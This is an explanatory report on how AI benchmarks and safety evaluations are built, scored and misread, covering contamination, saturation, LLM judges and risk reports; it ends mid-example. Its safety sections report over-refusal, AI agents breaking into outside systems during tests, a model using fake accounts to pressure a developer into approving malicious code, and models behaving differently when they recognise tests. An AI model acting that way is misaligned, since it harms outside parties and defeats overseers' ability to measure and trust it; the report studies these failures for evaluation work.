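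Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, removes the risk that a grader overlooks a gap. However, a model may use quirks of the language to change what it has to prove. MathArena runs a separate program that checks for this. GPT-5.5 solved 17% of MathArena's Lean problems, a much lower share than on other research questions. A Lean proof can take thousands of lines of code, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of translating the mathematics into Lean more than the difficulty of the mathematics itself.

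### How testers detect contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can let the model answer correctly without the knowledge or reasoning being tested. This can happen in every format, including proofs. Developers can search their training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test, but this misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders, who seldom have the data, can instead give a model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the item, though a model may remember the answer even if it can't complete the text.

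Other checks for memorisation compare scores. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K and looked for a drop in scores. A benchmark with both public and private questions allows a similar check. When Artificial Analysis compared the two sets for 86 models on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, with scores on the public questions slightly lower. Models that had memorised the public questions should have scored higher on them. The check would miss a leak that affected both sets equally, and it provides little evidence about any single model.

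Contamination is also a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use a distinction drawn by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do all the time. Between the two, it can be hard to tell how much of the solution the model found itself.

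### Writing new questions

The surest defence is to use questions written after the model was trained. LiveCodeBench continually collects new problems from programming contests. MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests and adds questions from recent papers every month. A language model drafts these monthly questions from the papers' abstracts and checks that each is clear, self-contained and impossible to derive from earlier work, and then a person reviews them.

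Using new questions to test models has drawbacks. The answers to MathArena's research questions are in public papers, so it cannot let models search the web, although mathematicians who use AI would normally allow it. Changing the questions also makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, since they may have answered different ones. MathArena estimates the missing scores from other models' results, which is cheaper than running every model on every question but adds statistical assumptions. Someone also has to keep writing and checking questions for as long as the test is in use.

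### What delays saturation

New questions protect against memorised answers, but models can still improve until the questions no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens across 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' age, size, format and other properties.

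A benchmark is called saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest score that seems attainable. If they are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the benchmark is called stagnated. For instance, all the top models may be stuck at 30% until someone invents a better training method.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the standard error and close to 0 when it is large. The standard error normally shrinks as a test gets longer. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100.

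On a test of that size, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 85% give an index of about 0.003. If the fifth-best score is 94% instead, the index rises to 0.91, which counts as very high saturation. But if the calculation used all 10,000 items, that one-point gap would be about three standard errors, which most statisticians would call a real difference. A test can therefore count as saturated on this index while still separating the leading models.

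By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of items. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, though most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band. The order of the benchmarks changed little, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are highly saturated. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated.

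Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age was still one of the strongest factors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula depends on the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Using a larger test is still good practice, because it can detect smaller differences.

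Several popular remedies for benchmark saturation showed no benefit. Benchmarks with open answers were as saturated as those with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Private test sets did no better than public ones, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out an advantage. Keeping a test private can prevent models from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at the task.

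Tests compiled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The study's summary presents this as a factor in durability, but the comparison is uncertain because the groups of benchmarks differed in age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing items regularly, publishing the uncertainty of scores, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. They don't regard saturation as bad in itself, because near-perfect scores on a valid test mean that models have mastered the task.

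### FrontierMath Tier 4

The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although FrontierMath had most of the protections that benchmark designers recommend. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 with 300 original problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write, and kept nearly all of them private. Leading models solved under 2%. Tier 4 added 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to QbitAI, each writer spent a few weeks on a short research project in their own field and condensed the result into a problem with an answer that a program could check.

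When Tier 4 came out, models had together solved only three of its problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

OpenAI found more mistakes in the test than expected while running it, and Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

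On the revised set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 90.2% before GPT-6 Astra took the lead. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise from 5%, because a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right. Privileged access is not a good explanation either. OpenAI's support for the project could raise suspicions about its own models, but Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, had already passed 90%.

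Shortcuts may have mattered more. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is good evidence of real problem solving in one case. The score alone could not have provided that evidence, because a program that checks only the final answer accepts both kinds of solution.

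Tier 4 was private, hard and written by experts, and it lasted 14 months. It had so few problems that each was worth more than two percentage points, so it could not have separated models near the top for long. But it showed how fast models were improving, which was probably its most valuable result.

One of its successors uses problems that nobody has solved. By August 2026, AI had settled several open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture, which it disproved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people announce such successes but not the failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Their benchmark therefore uses a fixed set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gives each model a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. There are no known solutions to leak, and a model can't score by guessing a number.

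GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. The low scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the test cannot rank the four models that scored zero any better than a saturated test could.

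## How safety and robustness are tested

A knowledge test rewards a model for answering, but in a safety test the best response may be to decline, and a fluent, accurate answer may be the worst. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Scales of Justitia*, survey safety tests under five main headings: toxicity, robustness, ethics, bias and fairness, and truthfulness. They treat accuracy and fluency as only the starting point, since a model can write well and still insult people, mislead them or help a criminal.

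Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* surveys 373 studies from 2018 to 2026 and considers safety tests and ordinary benchmarks together. Unlike the general surveys, it describes its search, which began with 2,734 records. Its main idea is that both kinds of test are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers who work to raise a safety score may raise it without making the model safer.

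### What each kind of test scores

Toxicity tests check whether a model produces offensive, hateful or otherwise harmful text. Testers typically give the model prompts that might provoke such text, then use a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to label each reply. The score is the share of replies labelled toxic, so it depends on both the model and the classifier.

Toxicity classifiers make systematic mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that the team behind the ToxiGen dataset found that existing classifiers relied too heavily on mentions of minority groups, so they flagged harmless sentences about these groups and missed subtle hate speech. To build harder examples, the team used a classifier to steer a text generator, and several existing classifiers performed poorly on the results. Another dataset, ToxicChat, contains real messages from chatbot users. Classifiers trained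 on older collections of harmful text did poorly on it, which is a reason to distrust toxicity scores from classifiers that haven't been tested on chatbot conversations. LifeTox covers advice about everyday life, which can be harmful without containing an offensive word, such as a suggestion that a grieving uncle should drink a bottle of vodka every night.

Bias tests compare how a model treats different groups. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes some groups learn less well and keeps recommending material that is too simple for them. A tester could describe the same pupil twice, changing only the name, and compare the recommendations. The score would be the difference between the two, so a model that gave every pupil the same overly simple material would get a perfect score.

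Truthfulness tests include TruthfulQA, which uses questions based on popular misconceptions, and tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users despite contrary evidence. In a simple sycophancy test, the model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the tester records whether the model changes its answer. A model that never changed its answers would pass, so a good test also includes correct objections to wrong answers.

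Refusal tests give a model requests it should turn down. Testers may ask plainly or use a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass the model's safety training. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce harmful help. This rate means little without the number of tries allowed. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same model. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the number of tries or the grading method was unclear. Language models often do the grading, which adds errors.

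Over-refusal tests contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" The score is the share of these requests that the model declines.

### Conduct as an agent

An agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, for example by deleting files or breaking into a computer, so testers have to examine the record of its actions as well as its final message. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, rated incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is how far it misled people. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and openly reports it rates high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, while one that skips half its task and claims to have finished may rate the opposite.

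A collection of incidents shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

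Four serious cases in 481 million transcripts would be a misleading failure rate. An automated scan found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and an agent without access cannot break into an outside system. A useful rate would divide by the number of times Claude had both internet access and a task that gave it an incentive to break in. Claude also did the second stage of the search, so the finding of no other serious cases depends partly on how well it recognises misconduct by models of its own family.

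### Why one safety score misleads

A model that refused every request would do perfectly on tests for toxicity, falsehoods and help with crime, and only the over-refusal test would show that it was useless.

Less extreme models raise the same problem. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 72% of harmful requests and answers 96% of harmless ones. Both average 84%. A homework service for young children might prefer model A, but a pharmacist who needs to know which doses are lethal might find it frustrating. However, model B would help many more people with bad intentions. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off among real models.

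Other properties can also conflict. More truthful answers can make a model more dangerous if the question is about building a weapon. A model trained to be agreeable may insult nobody but still confirm its users' mistakes. A weighted average can combine such results, but the weights depend on a judgement about which harms matter most, and readers can't recover that judgement from the total alone.

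*EvalSafetyGap* illustrates the problem with an audit of public evidence on ten models. It recommends reporting separately on capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosure, which is what a developer publishes about its safety work. A company could publish excellent documents about a model that is easy to jailbreak, and in a combined score the documents would partly offset that weakness. The audit is exploratory and too small to establish how the three relate across the industry. The case for separating them doesn't depend on the audit, though, because the example of A and B shows the problem with arithmetic alone.

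Separate scores are still hard to compare between companies. Ulurmak and Kurban mention HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which standardise important parts of refusal testing. But they found no protocol that covers several safety properties and has been used consistently on all the leading models. Developers choose different attacks, numbers of tries and graders, so one company's 95% refusal rate may reflect an easier test than another's 90%.

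### How much a changed question costs

Testers often summarise the effect of altering a benchmark's items with the performance drop rate:

> performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy on altered items ÷ accuracy on original items)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, or 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. A fall from 40% to 30% gives the same rate, although the model has lost only 10 percentage points rather than 20.

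Dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but it can favour weak models on multiple-choice tests. Suppose an alteration to a four-option test leaves two models guessing, so that both score about 25%. The model that started at 80% has a drop rate of 69%, and the one that started at 40% has a drop rate of 38%. The weaker model looks more robust, although both are now guessing.

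The drop rate can also hide unstable answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 original items right and 80 of the altered ones, its drop rate is zero. But 15 of the items it first got right may now be wrong, and 15 it first got wrong may now be right, which leaves only 65 right in both versions. A tester who cares whether a user's wording matters should report the 65 as well.

Finally, the rate doesn't show why accuracy fell. On the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, for example, refusals caused much of Claude 4.6 Opus's drop in accuracy. An alteration may also make the problem harder. If the café in the lemon problem buys 2,847 crates instead of 2, the score may fall just because the multiplication is harder.

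Liu and colleagues use "robustness" in a slightly different sense, to mean whether a model stays safe and stable under attack or in unexpected conditions. An average suits accidental changes such as typing errors, because users make many different ones, but it suits attacks much less well. If a model refuses 19 of 20 rewordings of a harmful request, its average refusal rate is 95%, but an attacker who tries all 20 still gets the help.

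### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores measure performance on a single try, but a company may need a model to do the same kind of job correctly five times in a row. If the model is right 97% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of that is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

A model's tries at the same question are seldom independent. If a model always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the other 3%, it gets 97% right on all five tries. Real models usually fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a score from one try can't show where.

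If errors are independent from one attempt to the next, a user can ask five times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.03%. If the model gets the same questions wrong every time, asking again doesn't help, but people can learn which questions to keep away from it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 easy questions, some in text and some with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change such things as the wording, objects or layout.

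The team at Google tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family. On that score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. (The average is close to the 86% calculated above only by coincidence.) Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

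All five scored 100% on a lenient version that required at least one success in each family. They could evidently do every kind of task, but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models with the lowest strict scores therefore looked almost as good as the best models when scored leniently, which is a strong reason to report both scores.

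These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user will see a model fail on an easy question. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and likely to make a failure look absurd. Everyday easy questions should therefore cause fewer errors. Any of those five models would also be at a disadvantage on the exam, since the team chose the questions partly because those models had made mistakes on them. These problems affect the comparison between one try and consistent success less, because both scores use the same questions.

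### Errors of seeing

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading. For example, a model that counts five mugs where there are four will get the wrong answer even if it subtracts correctly.

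*HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests 21 visual abilities separately, provides further evidence. For 61.8% of the counting items, no model gave a correct answer, and the best model read only 45.3% of the text recognition items correctly. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but scored below Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, so a better overall score did not guarantee a better score on every ability.

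When models from different companies all fail an item, a shared limitation is a more likely explanation than a quirk of one model. But an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, as the errors in FrontierMath showed, so these items are worth checking again. Together, the two tests are good evidence that leading models are still weak at vision. This matters for any job that starts with a picture, such as commenting on a photograph of a pupil's handwritten work.

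### From a test result to a claim of safety

A model that gives no harmful reply in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. In a service with a million conversations a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 3,000 failures daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since 3,000 successful break-ins would do far more harm than 3,000 rude replies.

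Even this calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and people will use the same system that was tested. Developers may change the model, connect it to new tools or add safeguards after the test. For example, the Claude models that broke into outside systems were running, as is standard in such tests, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Their behaviour is useful evidence about the models themselves but weaker evidence about the released products.

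A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which threatens the validity of the results. Test prompts can look artificial, with invented company names or implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. If a model behaves differently when it notices such signs, its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. A model might behave more carefully during a test and appear safer than it is, or it might attack a computer system because it believes the system is simulated and appear more dangerous than it is.

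Better scores on safety tests are hard to interpret because models may recognize that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Since either could improve the score, researchers need other evidence to distinguish them, such as comparisons of monitored and unmonitored conditions, more realistic tests, or records of how models behave in actual use.

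### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

A developer that wants to claim its models are safe has to combine test results with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

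Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards, including monitoring and isolated test environments, would probably stop much of the harm if a model misbehaved. Test results bear directly on only some of these claims, while others rest on experience with earlier models or on judgements about which dangers to consider.

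Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four arguments, each of which alone makes unnoticed misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. For instance, four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of a problem reduce them to a sixteenth. If all four depended on the same tests, and models could recognise those tests, the odds might fall by only half. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

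In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

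A low risk rating based on effective safeguards might still hold for a somewhat stronger model, but one based on the model's limited ability has to be justified again each time ability grows. The rapid rise in benchmark scores suggests this will happen often. A method that might miss a higher risk is a poor basis for the new justification.

The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't discover what that version left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The published criticism also makes heavy interference unlikely.

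In an earlier review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had claimed in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests indicated that the model could not do such work.

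Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

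## How answers are scored and scores compared

A benchmark score depends on the grader as well as the model. A program, a panel of mathematicians and a language model can give the same answers three different scores, and testers often choose among these graders by cost.

### Exact match and executable checks

Exact match takes almost no effort per answer once someone has written the answer key. Its typical error is rejecting a correct answer because the answer's form differs from the key's. This error often shows up as a strong model failing easy questions or scoring well below the figure its developer published.

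On MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in the required box, however detailed the instructions were. *Beyond Benchmarks* explains that MathArena now asks a model to restate any answer that the grading program can't read. A language model also checks the answers, and staff review the fewer than 1% on which it disagrees with the program.

A score can mislead even when the answers are marked correctly. On one set of programming problems, MathArena at first let models run code or use other tools only 20 times per problem. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Although the old limit was the same for every model, the scores partly measured how well a model could work within it.

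An executable check runs the model's work instead of comparing it with a stored answer. Testers write tests that a program has to pass, and they can use Lean for mathematics. These checks can accept a solution that nobody anticipated, but they cost more to build and run. When MathArena first released its Lean problems, GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer.

Executable checks can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that rejects a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. A Lean check might accept a proof that assumes an extra axiom, so MathArena rejects such proofs. The pass rate doesn't reveal either error, so someone has to read a sample of both the passing and the failing solutions.

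### Partial credit and human graders

Many mathematics contests give up to seven points per problem, so an incomplete proof can earn partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale for ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 contest problems. Five experts graded the proofs with a marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps, but caps the score at five if a key lemma is flawed.

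The extra detail in finer scores helps when choosing among answers. In one experiment, graders had to pick the best of 16 proofs of the same problem. A grader that could only mark proofs right or wrong picked ones worth 2.48 points on average. ProofGrader, the best automatic grader that Ma and colleagues built, averaged 4.14, and choosing by the experts' own marks would have averaged 4.62. If all 16 proofs are incomplete, right-or-wrong marking gives no reason to prefer any of them.

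Finer marks also leave more room for disagreement. When more than one expert graded a proof in ProofBench, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Such differences may average out over many proofs, but they matter more if the tester later turns the marks into passes and fails. The *MathNet* benchmark of olympiad problems counts six or seven points as correct, and its instructions allow the judge to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. The judge therefore has to give a half-finished proof either 1 or 6, which decides whether the proof counts as correct.

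Human grading is slow. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues had people judge whether AI agents' work met 2,458 criteria. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion, with two groups labelling everything independently.

The groups agreed on 90.4% of the labels. Because people who answer yes or no at random also agree fairly often, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

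> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Peng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.808. With observed agreement of 90.4%, this implies that chance agreement was about 50%: (0.904 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.808. Human errors show up as disagreements between graders, so a test with only one grader doesn't reveal them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, but different judges can disagree widely. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, had seven models solve 35 olympiad problems, then compared the marks of human experts with those of four language models. These are the scores, in percent, for four of the seven solvers when they worked without hints:

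| Solver | LLaMA-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Average of the four | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2 | 41.6 | 31.4 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.7 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 73.1 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 96.2 | 74.3 | 85.5 | 73.0 | 82.2 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.1 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 76.8 |

Claude's score ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%, depending on the judge. The set had only 35 problems, but all the judges graded the same ones, so an unlucky choice of problems can't explain the spread. LLaMA-4 gave all seven solvers higher scores than the experts did.

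The four judges' average mark for Claude is close to the experts' only because generous and strict marks happened to cancel out. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average was 16 points too low. Wen and colleagues conclude that the judges broadly reproduce the experts' ranking. The judges separated strong solvers from weak ones, but their average marks put the experts' top three in reverse order. The gaps between those three are small for a test of 35 problems, so neither order is certain.

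All four judges are old models by now, and none of them scored MathNet's main results. Wen and colleagues used GPT-5 for that and gave it a reference solution, so the comparison is weak evidence about how accurate the main results are.

Newer judges do better. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0%, the same as the final score after human review, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. This comparison probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, whose solutions often involved pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had together found every relevant mistake.

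A judge's accuracy depends on the grading materials it is given as well as on the choice of model. Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders on ProofBench. With only general instructions, all six scored too high, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points out of seven. Adding the marking scheme reduced every model's error, and helped more than adding a reference solution. DeepSeek-R1's average error, for example, fell from 2.84 points to 1.30 with the scheme alone. ProofGrader, which uses the scheme and a reference solution and combines several rounds of grading, had an average error of 0.93. Some of this gain may come from the models learning the experts' conventions, since the experts had used the same schemes.

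In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), Sapkota and Murshed found the opposite tendency. Six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini graded 28 students' answers to a seven-question university exam in discrete mathematics. The first instructions demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models marked too harshly. More liberal instructions reduced the average error for all six, with ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking going from 2.29 points per question to 1.87. Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal instructions after seeing the harsh marks, so the improvement needs confirming on another exam.

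Judges were too lenient in one study and too strict in the other, so a tester can't apply a standard correction. Instead, the tester can have people grade a sample of answers from the test itself and compare their grades with the judges'.

### Judging one criterion at a time

A rubric divides a broad judgement into smaller ones, which should be easier to make and check. Peng and colleagues had 18 models judge human-labelled criteria, some for research reports and the rest for records of programming work. In one example, the criterion was whether an agent had kept its instructions hidden. The agent rightly refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted those instructions in its refusal. The judge passed the agent on this criterion because the refusal was correct.

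Peng and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied criteria and the share of unsatisfied criteria that the judge identified correctly. A judge that marks every criterion as satisfied gets 50%, even if most of them are. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of programming records, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the human labellers averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the programming records, so the best models were about as accurate as a person.

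That is good evidence for using judges on clear criteria, but not on vague ones. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, whereas a tester's new rubric has not been screened this way. MathArena used a model to draft its olympiad rubrics, but most needed substantial revision. Some drafts did not allow for minor variations on valid approaches, and small flaws in wording caused much of the disagreement between judges and people.

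The judges' two main errors were accepting partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with programming records and too lenient with research reports, so a single model's strictness can vary with the material it judges.

Testers can save money by asking a judge about several criteria at once. This made little difference to judges' performance on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens. On programming records, which averaged 49,000 tokens, every judge tested got worse with four or five criteria per request, often by more than ten points. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helped, but three to five votes gave most of the benefit.

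A panel of different judges can also correct some of the mistakes that one judge makes consistently. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on programming records. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Real judges share some errors, so the gain will be smaller.

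### Position, length and self-preference

Random errors by a judge bring scores closer together but usually don't change the ranking. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model right 80% of the time will score 74% on average, and one right 60% of the time will score 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better model still scores higher. A bias towards particular models or kinds of answer is worse because it can reverse the order, and adding test items doesn't remove it.

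Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, for example first in a pair. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will seem better than its rival. A tester can detect this by swapping the answers and asking again, and can count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of requests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feuer and colleagues that found this bias, as well as biases from length and the order of criteria in a rubric.

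Length bias is a preference for longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. A judge shows this bias if it raises its mark after someone pads an answer with repetition. For the olympiad, MathArena had a model rewrite every proof in a standard format and cut obvious redundancies, such as restating the problem, without changing the mathematics. Staff checked that the model had followed these instructions reliably. The rewriting also hides some of the style by which a judge might recognise a model's work.

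Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of closely related models. A high mark for its own work doesn't prove self-preference, because the judge may overrate every model. On the 2026 olympiad, Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own solutions 11.9 points above their final score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.0 points above, which fits self-preference. But Gemini overrated Claude's solutions by 19.1 points and its own by only 11.3. Both judges may instead have missed mistakes, and Claude's solutions were weaker and contained more of them. Six problems are too few to tell which explanation is right.

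MathArena's main remedy was a jury of three models from different companies. When the three marks were close, MathArena took the lowest, because judges tend to be generous. When they were not, each judge was given all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. The jury's totals came within a point of the final scores for the three solvers whose results MathArena reports in detail. But MathArena did not test how much the jury reduced self-preference, and taking the lowest mark would make scores less accurate if the judges were already too strict.

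Testers can also give the judge an easier question. In MathArena's test with false statements, the judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have proved the statement, not find the flaw in the proof. Manual checks found the judge almost perfectly accurate.

### Correlation and agreement

A judge can rank answers well and still give the wrong marks. Correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between two graders, so reducing a judge's error need not raise its correlation with human marks. In the discrete mathematics exam, liberal instructions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total from 12.66 points to 8.00, but its correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, the fall in correlation could be chance.

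The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) takes account of both ranking and level. The 2 stands for a model in which the graders, like the answers, are a sample from a larger group, and the 1 means that the result describes a single grader's marks, not an average over several. For n answers and k graders, the formula is:

> ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) ÷ [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) ÷ n]

MSR measures how much the answers differ, MSC measures how much the graders differ in their average mark, and MSE measures the remaining variation. Each is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom.

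Suppose an expert gives three reports 2, 5 and 8 points, and a machine gives them 4, 7 and 10.

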